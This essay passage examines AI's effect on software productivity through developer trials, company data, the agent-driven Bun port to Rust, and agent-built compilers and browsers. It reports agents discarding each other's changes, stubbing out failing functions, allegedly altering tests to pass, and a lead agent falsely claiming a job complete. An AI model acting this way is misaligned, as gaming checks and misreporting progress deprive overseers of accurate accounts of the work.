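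METR (2026) ran a second trial, starting in August 2025, with newer tools. For ten developers from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Some of them worked on smaller and less mature projects, where AI should help more if size and age are the obstacle. The new group's estimated gain was smaller, but the intervals are too wide to draw a conclusion.

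METR considers the new estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks where AI saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

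*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup across the same data, and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The difference supports METR's concern about the missing tasks but can't show how much time AI would have saved on them. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. That seems right, but how much faster is unknown.

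### A company that doubled its pull requests

Company records cover more developers over a longer time, but without random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that other developers can review before someone merges it into the main code.

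The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute a smaller, 1.46-fold increase to AI. They compared the change in each developer's output after the developer started using AI with the change among coworkers in the same months. Two other methods gave average effects of starting to use AI of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

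Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain in pull requests. There was also little sign that developers had split their work into smaller pieces to meet a target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But AI may write more lines than a task needs, so larger pull requests don't prove that developers accomplished more.

The result most relevant to the complexity brake is that AI raised output more in newer code. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in repositories (separate stores of code) that the company had created since 2022. In older repositories, the estimated increase was 12% and not statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups was significant. Older code may be harder for anyone to change, or harder for AI to understand. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, which could explain the difference even if age itself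 had no effect.

He and colleagues regard this company as close to a best case because it did not limit spending on commercial AI tools. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, measured a much smaller effect across 160,000 developers on GitHub. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this had raised code contributions by 3.6%.

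### More code, few extra releases

Pull requests and lines of code don't measure how much finished software reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) therefore followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through successive stages of production, up to releases, the numbered versions that a project publishes. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work alone.

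| Output | Autocomplete | Agent working alongside | Agent working alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | 1.3 times |

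AI has increased programmers' output by far more than the tenfold gain that Brooks doubted if output is measured in lines of code, but by 30% if it is measured in releases. Brooks's forecast extended only to 1996, but the difference between these figures shows how much the estimated gain depends on the measure used.

The last column adds up separate effects that Demirer and colleagues estimated partly on different people. The autocomplete figures come from developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022, and the agent figures from those who adopted agents in 2025, so nobody observed one group going from no AI to 180% more commits. Working alongside an agent also raised commits less among more active developers, by 62% in the most active quarter compared with 217% in the least active.

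Developers may adopt a tool just as they start a burst of work, which would make any tool seem to raise output. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other raised them by 23%. That increase is well below the 109% for agents working alongside the developer, but about the same as those agents' effect on releases.

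Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work. Suppose a stage receives *x* times as much from the previous one, while people do the same amount of work as before. With the values that they fitted to the autocomplete data, the stage's output is multiplied by

(0.75·*x*^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human work. Autocomplete multiplied lines by 3.28, so the formula predicts 1.55 times as many changed files, close to the measured 1.51. Even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by a factor of only 4^(1/3), or about 1.59. After four more such stages, releases would rise by just 9%. Working alongside an agent raised releases by 20%, which is consistent with agents also helping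 with later stages.

The model is highly simplified, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge, and a good fit to a few points doesn't show that human work causes the pattern. Counting releases may also understate the gain, because a team that still publishes one version a month could be putting twice as much into each.

Other evidence suggests that the extra code had little effect on users. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new applications rose in three of four online marketplaces and changed little in the fourth. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. The extra applications may have been poor, or people may not have found them or needed them.

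### Whether review is the new bottleneck

Writing code has always been a minority of the work. QSM's *Software Estimation Best Practices* cites an estimate that coding and basic testing take 30% of the effort on a medium or large project. If that is right, doubling their speed would save 15% of the total effort. Making them instantaneous would raise output by at most 43%, since the other 70% of the work would remain. The gains in releases that Demirer and colleagues found are within this limit.

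At the company that He and colleagues studied, the remaining work put pressure on reviewers. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, partly because there were more developers, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. These figures imply that roughly nine times as many pull requests went through without any human review.

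Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took 20% longer from first human review to merging than other pull requests of the same size by the same author. This is consistent with reviewers being short of time, though the AI-written changes may have been harder in ways that size doesn't reflect.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source repositories from 224 organisations working on AI. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. AI use alone may therefore not reduce review much in projects where people still expect code to be reviewed.

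Review has probably become a bigger constraint where AI writes most of the code, but a company can relax it by requiring less human review. The company with the doubling target did so and met the target. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not become a larger share of pull requests, and developers were no more likely to follow their AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures are some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they would miss faults that nobody has noticed yet and design problems that only slow down later changes. The company's code grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million between 2024 and 2026, and its developers will have to maintain the extra lines whether or not anyone read them closely before merging.

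## Netscape and Bun: rewriting a system instead of evolving it

When a program becomes hard to change, its owner can accept the extra work or replace the program. Programmers have long treated a complete rewrite as one of the worst decisions a software company can make, and their usual example is Netscape's web browser. But in May 2026, AI agents rewrote more than half a million lines of Bun, a widely used program, in 11 days.

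### When a rewrite pays for itself

A rewrite is worthwhile if it costs less than the extra work that the old system would add to all future changes. Writing the new code is only part of that cost. Customers also wait for features while the programmers are busy, and the new program brings back some faults that somebody had already fixed in the old one. Suppose a firm expresses all three costs in person-days:

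| Cost of the rewrite | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Writing the new system | 2,000 |
| Delay to new features | 600 |
| Fixing old faults again | 400 |
| Total | 3,000 |

If a typical change takes ten days in the old system and seven in the new one, a team has to make 1,000 changes to recover the 3,000 days of work it spent on the rewrite. At 200 changes a year, that would take five years.

This assumes that the new system keeps its advantage. If the saving shrinks by half a day per change each year, because the new code becomes tangled faster than the old, the team saves 600 days in the first year, 500 in the second, and nothing from the seventh year on. That totals 2,100 days, so the rewrite never saves as much time as it took. The faster new code becomes tangled, the less a rewrite is worth, unless it takes little enough work to repeat.

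Rewrites also tend to take longer than planned. In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely describes how a nine-month estimate typically turns into 18 months or more, because other programmers keep adding features to the old system that the new one also needs. If each month of work on the old system adds half a month to the rewrite, nine months of work takes 9/(1 − 0.5), or 18 months. Freezing the old system avoids this, but customers then get no new features until the rewrite is finished.

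### Netscape's three years without a major release

Netscape released version 4.0 of its browser in June 1997. In October 1998 it decided to discard most of the code and start again around a new layout engine, the part of a browser that turns a page's code into what appears on the screen. Netscape never released a version 5, and version 6 didn't appear until November 2000. In the meantime, Microsoft released versions 4 and 5 of its competing browser, Internet Explorer.

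The programmer Joel Spolsky attacked Netscape's decision to rewrite its browser in an April 2000 essay, *Things You Should Never Do, Part I*. He argued that programmers want to discard old code mainly because code is harder to read than to write, which makes old code seem worse than it is. His example was a simple function that had grown to two pages. The additions that looked like clutter were bug fixes, such as one for computers with little memory and another for users who pulled out a floppy disk while the program was reading it. Some of these bugs had taken weeks of real use to find. A team that starts again loses the knowledge contained in those fixes, and Spolsky saw no reason to expect a better result the second time.

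Spolsky wrote this before anyone could know how the new code would turn out. Its developers used it to build Firefox, which they released in November 2004. Five years later, Firefox had roughly 30% of the browser market. MacCormack and colleagues also found that the redesign had made the code more modular. But the rewrite may have been bad for the company, since Firefox arrived six years after the decision, and by then Netscape's owner, AOL, had laid off most of the remaining programmers.

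The Netscape case is weak evidence for or against rewriting, because nobody knows how the old code would have fared. Microsoft supplied Internet Explorer free with Windows, so Netscape was already losing users in 1998 and might have lost them with any browser.

### Overdesign and gradual replacement

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks had warned about another danger, which he called the second-system effect. Designers are cautious on their first system and save their extra ideas for the second, which becomes bloated when they put them all in. His main example was OS/360, which was the second system for most of its designers. It permanently set aside 26 bytes of memory to handle 31 December in leap years, a job he thought the computer's operator could have done. Brooks didn't oppose all rewriting, and the same book advised teams to plan to throw away their first version, though he later called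 that advice too simplistic.

A team can avoid much of the risk by replacing one part at a time. In a booking system, programmers could write a new fares module, send the same bookings to the old and new modules for a month, compare the prices, and then switch off the old one. Customers get each improvement as soon as it is ready, and the team can stop at any point. Martin Fowler named this approach after the strangler fig, a plant that grows around a tree and eventually takes its place.

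Gradual replacement has its own drawbacks. The team has to write temporary code to connect old and new parts, and sometimes has to maintain both versions for years. Each part must also be separable from the rest of the system. If forty modules read the same stored data directly, a replacement for any one of them still has to work with the old format. The most tangled systems, which would benefit most from replacement, are therefore the hardest to replace gradually.

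### How agents ported Bun

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and includes related tools such as a package manager and a test runner. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in the programming language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used AI agents to translate it into Rust. His account is detailed but not independent, because he works for the AI company Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

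His main reason was a long list of memory faults. Zig programmers have to write code to release memory when the program has finished with it. If they forget, the program leaks memory, and if they release it twice or use it afterwards, the program may crash. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects code that uses memory after releasing it, except in blocks marked "unsafe".

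Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate it, and he would never have stopped other work for that long. He also rejected a gradual port because of the temporary code it would need.

He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and had agents record how long each piece of stored data needed to last. After a trial on three files, he started the full port, which used about 50 automated workflows. Typically, one agent wrote code, two others looked for faults, and a fourth corrected them. The reviewers saw the change but not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, they caught code that compiled without errors but would have released the same memory twice.

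About two minutes into the full run, the agents began to undo each other's work. One set aside the unsaved changes in their shared copy of the code, another restored changes that had been set aside, and a third ran a command that discards unsaved changes. Sumner banned those commands and divided 64 agents among four copies of the code. This largely solved the problem, probably because the agents could translate most files separately.

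At first none of the new code worked. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents used as a list of tasks. The hardest errors came from circular dependencies. The Zig program had been a single unit, but Sumner wanted the new version split into about 100 parts that could be compiled separately, and such parts can't depend on each other in a circle. Some agents also replaced functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins, until Sumner changed their instructions.

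The tests mattered most. Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, so the same tests could run on the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, once every test passed on all six platforms. He says nobody skipped or deleted a test, though that does not rule out altering tests. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics accused the project of altering some tests so that the Rust version would pass.

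At Anthropic's public prices, the port cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per line of Zig, excluding Sumner's time and all the work after the merge. The first stable release in Rust, version 1.4, came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge and 100 days after the previous stable release. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, a complaint written by the Bun user Piirainen shortly before that release, called the gap between stable releases the longest since 2022 and listed several dates that Sumner had announced and missed. Version 1.4 also contained many new features, so the port may not have caused the whole delay. But Bun's developers avoided freezing their work for a year, which a port by hand would have required.

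### Faults removed and faults added

Rust did help with memory. In one test, Sumner had Bun bundle the same small project 2,000 times. The last Zig version leaked about 3 megabytes each time and was using 6.7 gigabytes by the end, while the Rust version levelled off at 0.6 gigabytes. His team had tried to fix this leak in Zig but did not merge the fix, partly because Zig does not release memory automatically and they couldn't be confident that the fix was right.

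The protection is incomplete. In July, about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust (3.5%) were inside unsafe blocks, mostly where Bun calls libraries written in C or C++. The compiler now checks the rest, so Piirainen goes too far in taking the number of these blocks as a sign that the port failed to deliver memory safety. But a mistake in an unsafe block can damage data anywhere in the program, and Bun's notes for version 1.4.1 still list crashes caused by using memory that the program had already released.

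The port also introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the developers had fixed by July. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Zig's `assert` checks a condition in every build, but Rust's `debug_assert!` disappears from the version users receive, along with any code inside its brackets. In one place, that code added a file to a list, so the program worked for developers, whose build kept the check, but failed for users.

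In another case, an agent left a temporary value in the code that reduced the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded that limit, but evidently no test had come near it. The lower limit also exposed an old mistake that the agents had copied from the Zig code.

The notes for version 1.4.1 list at least five further faults as regressions in 1.4.0. For example, Bun could no longer delete certain folders or find some addresses on private networks. The port didn't necessarily cause these faults, because version 1.4 also had new features and rewritten networking code. Ordinary changes cause regressions too, such as one introduced in 1.4.1 and fixed in 1.4.2.

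The best evidence that the port works is that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used it since 17 June. Sumner reports that the program started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". The programmer Simon Willison checked his copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files in it (*9 posts tagged "bun"*, 2026). Millions of people were therefore running the new code before its official release. But they were all running the same application, which doesn't use every function of Bun, so this is weaker evidence that the port works for other uses.

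### Andrew Kelley's objections

Andrew Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Bun's developers before the port, so he isn't neutral either. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), he argues that teams remove faults mainly by spending time on them. His example is TigerBeetle, a database whose developers also use Zig and put in that time. By his account, Bun's developers rushed from feature to feature and let technical debt grow.

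He also asks why anyone should trust Bun's tests to check a million lines of unreviewed code when they had missed so many faults in the Zig version. Rust's compiler partly answers this objection because it now catches many of the memory faults that the tests missed. The code also had some review, since agents checked every change and Sumner read much of it himself. But the compiler can't check whether a translation behaves like the original, and the 19 regressions show that the tests and the reviewing agents missed some differences.

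Kelley is right that some of the claimed benefits have little to do with Rust. Sumner credits a speed gain of 2% to 5% to cross-language optimisation, which Kelley says Zig also supports. Much of the reduction in Bun's file size came from separate work. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code's processor use halved, and attributes this to changes in how Bun manages memory. Bun's developers could presumably have made those changes in Zig.

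Kelley's question about compilation speed matters more for how long future changes will take. The Zig compiler is about as large as Bun was before the port, and Kelley can rebuild it in 90 milliseconds after an edit. Sumner's post doesn't include a comparable figure for Bun in Rust. If the port made rebuilds slower, programmers and agents now have to wait longer after every edit.

AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port as serious engineering, citing its trial run, reviewing agents and repeated tests. That description of the method seems fair, but a careful port can still be the wrong project. Two groups have continued Bun in Zig. OpenNET's *Представлены Buz и Cruller, форки JavaScript-платформы Bun, продолжающие развитие на языке Zig* reports that one of them, Buz, has removed about 11,000 lines of old code. Its author opposes AI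 but plans to use it for the clean-up because he thinks sorting out about 600,000 lines by hand is unrealistic. Buz and the Rust version started from nearly the same code, so it could eventually be possible to compare cleaning up a program with porting it, though Bun has far more resources.

### Design problems that survive a port

Sumner deliberately kept Bun's architecture so that the Rust code would look like a translation of the Zig and his team would recognise it. The port removed a class of faults and much of the effort of avoiding them by hand, which is accidental complexity in Brooks's sense. Apart from the circular dependencies, it left most of the connections between Bun's parts as they were. A feature that required edits to ten Zig files probably requires edits to ten Rust files. Nobody has published how long similar changes took before and after the port, so Bun provides no direct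 evidence about the complexity brake.

One commenter in a forum discussion of Kelley's post, *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, argued that the $165,000 rewrite had only added to Bun's technical debt. A traditional rewrite would have produced idiomatic Rust, whereas Bun's developers still have to make the new code idiomatic. Sumner agrees that this work remains and plans to do it gradually. But most of the debt was already in the Zig version.

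Willison (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, thinks coding agents have changed the old rule against rewrites, and for ports they clearly have. Spolsky's warning applies much less to a port than to a redesign such as Netscape's, because a line-by-line translation carries over the odd-looking bug fixes even if nobody remembers what they were for. In a redesign, the old fixes often have no obvious place, so someone has to know which behaviour each one protected. But only a redesign can remove the complexity that has built up in the system's structure.

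Suppose agents cut both the writing effort and the delay in the break-even example by 95%, but the new system still lost the same repairs from the old system. The rewrite would then take 530 person-days: 100 for writing, 30 for delay and 400 for fixing old faults again. It would break even after 177 changes, or about 11 months instead of five years. Three-quarters of the 530 person-days would come from behaviour that nobody had recorded. A test that captures an old repair could then be worth more than the code that performs it.

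Programmers can recover some of the missing record from the old program by giving both versions the same inputs and comparing the results. Sumner's team did this when it later ported a tool that checks TypeScript programs for errors. The port passed all 51,210 of the original's conformance checks, but Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, considered that insufficient for such a complex program. The team therefore deliberately misconfigured 72 open-source projects and compared the two tools' error messages. Such comparisons cover only the inputs that somebody thinks to try. In a redesign, some differences are also intentional, so a person has to decide which ones are mistakes.

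If tests and comparisons captured everything users rely on, an owner could replace tangled code whenever it became too hard to change. The owner would still have to keep the tests and requirements up to date, and these could themselves become harder to change. Gergely thinks repeating Bun's port requires an extremely good test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. Many old systems have neither, including some that their owners most want to replace.

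## A C compiler and a web browser written by teams of AI agents

The agents that ported Bun translated a finished program and kept its design. In two other projects of early 2026, agents wrote large programs from scratch. One was a C compiler, which turns C programs into processor instructions, and the other was a web browser. In each project, many agents worked on the same code at once, so the two offer some evidence on whether teams of agents have the same coordination problems as teams of people.

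### Sixteen agents and one compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes an experiment in which 16 copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler in Rust over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. The compiler cost just under $20,000, or about 20 cents a line, and could build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families. On one of them, it still relied on GCC, an established free compiler, for a piece of start-up code.

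The agents had no manager and couldn't send each other messages. Each worked on its own copy of the code. To claim a task, an agent put a text file named after the task in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system Git rejected the second claim, and that agent had to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted its text file. The changes often conflicted, but Carlini reports that the agents could resolve the conflicts.

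### Starting every session without a memory

Each session began with an empty context window, with no information about the compiler or the agent's earlier work. Carlini says agents spent significant time orienting themselves, especially on large projects. He had them keep detailed notes on the state of the work. He also limited the tests' output to a few lines so that it wouldn't fill the context window.

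Carlini doesn't say how long the agents took to orient themselves. If all 16 agents ran without a break, the average session lasted about 2.7 hours. An agent that needed 15 minutes to orient itself would spend 9% of that time doing so. If the program grew until orientation took an hour, that share would rise to 37%, and the average change would take longer even if no single edit had become harder. Good notes might keep orientation short as the program grows.

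An agent has to learn its way around the project in every session, not just once like the newcomers Brooks described, but it doesn't take up an experienced colleague's time as they did.

Clearing an agent's conversation can also help. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had single agents rebuild existing programs for 8 to 12 hours, until progress slowed. They then either let the conversation continue or cleared it every three hours. In all six comparisons, the agent with the cleared conversation made faster progress in the first hour. On one task, the agent that kept its conversation spent that hour checking syntax highlighting, the one open item in its notes. Agents that started fresh tried out the whole program and got 10 to 20 more tests to pass within half an hour. In the other five comparisons, though, the final scores were close. Most of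 these programs were also far smaller than the compiler, so a fresh agent probably needed much less time to learn its way around the code.

### When every agent hit the same bug

At first the work on the compiler was easy to divide. There were hundreds of separate tests, and each agent picked a different failing test. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent tried to get a different open-source program to compile.

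Compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 agents didn't help.

Carlini used GCC to divide the task. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its files correctly. If not, the test could switch some of those files back to GCC and try again. If one file among 1,000 is miscompiled, halving the number of candidates each time finds it in about ten attempts. This let each agent look for different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those took a further search.

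Brooks thought debugging was largely sequential. Debugging the kernel build was sequential too, but only because the test revealed one fault at a time. A better test removed this limit, but it required a finished compiler to compare with, and most new programs have no finished equivalent.

### Late regressions and Lattner's review

Near the end of the project, the agents often broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini introduced automatic checks to block changes that failed the tests, but he reports that new features and fixes still frequently broke something. He also tried hard to fix several remaining faults, without full success. For example, Linux limits its start-up code to 32 kilobytes, but the agents' compiler produced more than 60, so GCC had to supply that code instead. Carlini concluded that the compiler had "nearly reached the limits" of what the model could do.

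This looks like the complexity brake, but Carlini didn't count the regressions or compare how long similar changes took early and late in the project. The tasks left at the end were also the ones the agents had so far failed to complete.

Earlier models got stuck sooner. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. How far the work got therefore depended on the model as well as the task. A better model may cope with more tangled code, or it may write less tangled code.

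Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, examined the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) and compared it to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. He found the design competent but saw nothing new in it. Several choices seemed intended to pass the tests rather than handle C in general, and he doubted that the compiler would work well on other programs.

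Lattner also noticed that the first major commit already contained the compiler's basic structure, which followed standard practice. This probably made coordination easier, because the agents didn't have to negotiate a design. Textbooks explain how to divide a compiler into stages, and the model had learned this from existing compilers. A program without a standard design might be harder to divide among agents.

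### Cursor's browser

Cursor, which makes the code editor used in METR's first trial, tried a similar experiment with many more agents. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Wilson Lin, is the company's account. In the first version, agents of equal rank claimed tasks in a shared file, which they had to lock before changing. They held the lock too long, forgot to release it, or changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three would have.

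If each agent must hold the lock for a share *s* of its working time, at most 1/*s* agents can be fully productive. A limit of two or three agents implies that each held the lock for a third to a half of its time, far longer than it takes to write down a task. The limit came from how the agents used the lock and would have been the same for a much simpler program.

Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an edit only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead. None took responsibility for the whole browser.

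In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes several further attempts. A lead agent that had to plan, supervise, review and merge began to stop work at random and claim that the job was complete. Another agent that checked every change before merging held up hundreds of workers. In the final design, a planner divides the project and can hand parts of it to subplanners. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the code and reports to the planner that requested it, without talking to other workers.

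This version ran for a week and, at its peak, made about 1,000 commits an hour. In an interview with Willison, Lin said that about 2,000 agents were running at once. He describes the system as scaling linearly, but he measures this in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so any tokens used to redo another agent's work also count.

Lin reports that the browser took trillions of tokens, at least several hundred times the compiler's 2.1 billion, for perhaps 10 to 30 times as many lines. This is only weak evidence that the larger team was less efficient, because the two accounts may count repeated reading differently and Lin's total may include failed attempts.

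When Cursor required every commit to be correct, one small mistake could halt the whole system, because many agents tried to fix it at once and got in each other's way. Cursor gained some of its speed by allowing commits with errors and relying on other agents to fix them soon afterwards. Lin says the error rate stayed low and steady, but he gives no figures.

### What outsiders found in the browser's code

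The size of the browser is uncertain. Lin reports more than 1 million lines of code, Cursor's chief executive announced more than 3 million, and a Cursor speaker quoted by R&D World said 1.3 million in six days. They may have counted different files or different versions.

The chief executive also said the agents had written the rendering engine, the part that draws web pages, from scratch. The forum commenter nindalf pointed out that they had used existing libraries to read web pages and run JavaScript, and called the browser an existing engine "with extra steps". Lin later acknowledged that the agents had used some libraries they could have written themselves.

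Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, notes that the first published version of the browser had no build instructions and was failing its own automatic checks. After Cursor added instructions, he built it and opened two websites. The pages were readable and mostly correct, but a huge plus sign floated near Google's search button. Willison took such mistakes as a sign that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing engine, which makes nindalf's verdict too harsh. Another commenter, polyglotfacto, objected that the code controlling when the browser redraws a page made no sense and ignored web standards.

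Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which put it among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees. The code scored 2.1 for architecture because its parts were tightly coupled. The firm, which sells the tool that produced these scores, estimates that changes would take about four times as long as in a system with a score of 4. It based this estimate on analysing the code, and nobody timed agents making changes. Lin says new agents could still understand the code and make progress, but he didn't time them either.

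Lin's account suggests that the program's structure affected the agents' speed. The first design couldn't grow into a full browser. In a later run, agents split the program into many parts that could be compiled separately. This left the code badly broken for a few days, but the agents then produced several times as much, mainly because they spent less time waiting for the compiler. The later run also had better instructions, which may have contributed.

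### Comparing one agent with a team

Neither Carlini nor Lin gave the same job to teams of different sizes and compared the finished programs. In a forum reply, Willison wrote that he was still waiting for concrete evidence that swarms of parallel agents were worthwhile.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on the same computing budget. The best teams did 81% better on financial analysis, where agents can research separate questions at the same time. All teams did 39% to 70% worse on planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last. Teams did 2% to 15% worse on repairing faults in real software, but each combination of model and team attempted only 20 of these repairs, so this difference could be due to chance. Because the budgets were equal, the study doesn't show what a company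 gains by paying for more agents.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied the number of agents from 1 to 32 on eight small web applications. They call about eight agents the most efficient size because the number of tokens per agent was lowest there. That doesn't follow, because the total number of tokens kept rising. If one agent uses a million tokens on an application and eight agents use half a million each, the number per agent halves, but the application takes four times as many tokens.

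The best evidence comes from Lyu and colleagues, who used later models. They compared agents working alone with agents that could delegate to others, which typically started seven to ten of them. On randomly chosen tasks, delegation raised the share of tests passed by only 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. Two runs of the same kind on the same task differed by about 7 points. On one of the two sets of tasks, teams finished in 19 minutes instead of 27.

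Teams helped more on hard tasks. The table covers 16 hard tasks in which agents rebuilt a program and could run the original to compare results. The last column shows the effect of adding one sentence that told an agent working alone to study the original first.

| Model | Tests passed by one agent | Gain from a team | Extra cost of a team | Gain from the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 8.8 points | 275% | 6.7 points |
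| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | 6.0 points | 291% | 0.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | 2.8 points | 176% | −1.5 points |

With the oldest of the three models, most of the team's advantage seems to have come from extra checking, which a single agent could also do if told to. Lyu and colleagues conclude that teams matter less as models improve. The average gains support this, but the median gains were 4.9, 6.7 and 3.1 points, so the decline is less regular than it looks in the table.

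In Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, a mathematical model leads to a related prediction about people who each direct their own agents. The time that *n* people need for a project is

*cE*/*n* + *βn* + *γτn*

where *E* is the size of the project, *c* the human effort per unit of it, *β* the cost of coordinating people, *τ* how much agents speed each person up, and *γ* the cost of combining their output. The best team size is √(*cE*/(*β* + *γτ*)). With Liang's example values, it falls from 100 people without AI to 18 when agents make each person ten times as productive, and the time falls from 100 units to 55.

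The best team size falls mostly because less human work remains. If combining the output took no effort, the best team would still shrink to 32, and the time would fall to 32 units. Liang chose the values, so the example shows only what follows from his assumptions, not how real teams behave.

### Which human problems recurred

Some familiar problems did not recur. Workers on the browser exchanged no messages, so communication didn't grow with the number of pairs of workers. Carlini assigned one agent to remove duplicated code and another to write documentation, so he didn't have to persuade volunteers to do the tidying.

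Other problems came from the tools. Git and Rust's build tool use locks designed for one person at a computer, so hundreds of agents had to wait for them. The disk also slowed down when all the agents compiled at once. Cursor's trouble with its task list may also have been a tool problem. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) reports that a system of temporary claims and shared task records cut duplicate work from 78% of completed work to none, and more than tripled the number of different tasks agents finished per round.

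Agents without a leader avoided hard tasks, much as people may when nobody is responsible for the result. Their instructions could have caused this, since Lin found that the wording of prompts mattered more than the model. Giving planners responsibility for parts of the program solved most of the problem. Having one agent approve everything created a bottleneck, as it would in a human team.

Collisions between agents recurred, and they depended on how closely the code was coupled. In scripted tests, *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) found that *n* agents rewriting one file at the same time produced *n* − 1 conflicts. Scheduling the work in advance prevented all of them with up to 32 agents, whereas warnings came too late. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) found that dividing work by file raised costs by 60% without improving the result. Giving closely coupled files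 to the same agent improved quality and speed and lowered costs, but it limits how many agents can work at once if most of a program is closely coupled.

Even when work is divided neatly, someone has to handle the connections between the parts. When a team of agents in Lyu and colleagues' study built a Lua interpreter, the main agent wrote the core and assigned each of nine libraries to a different agent. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent provided it, so the team failed 69 tests that a single agent passed.

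Agents working alone also broke coupled code. In both single-agent and team runs, agents often added a check to code that every input passed through, and the check then rejected valid input for other features. In one team run, the main agent added a check that made a compiler reject any text string followed by a line break. The agent then ran 27 tests of its own, and all passed, but every test program was one line long.

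## How AI-written code ages when agents keep extending it

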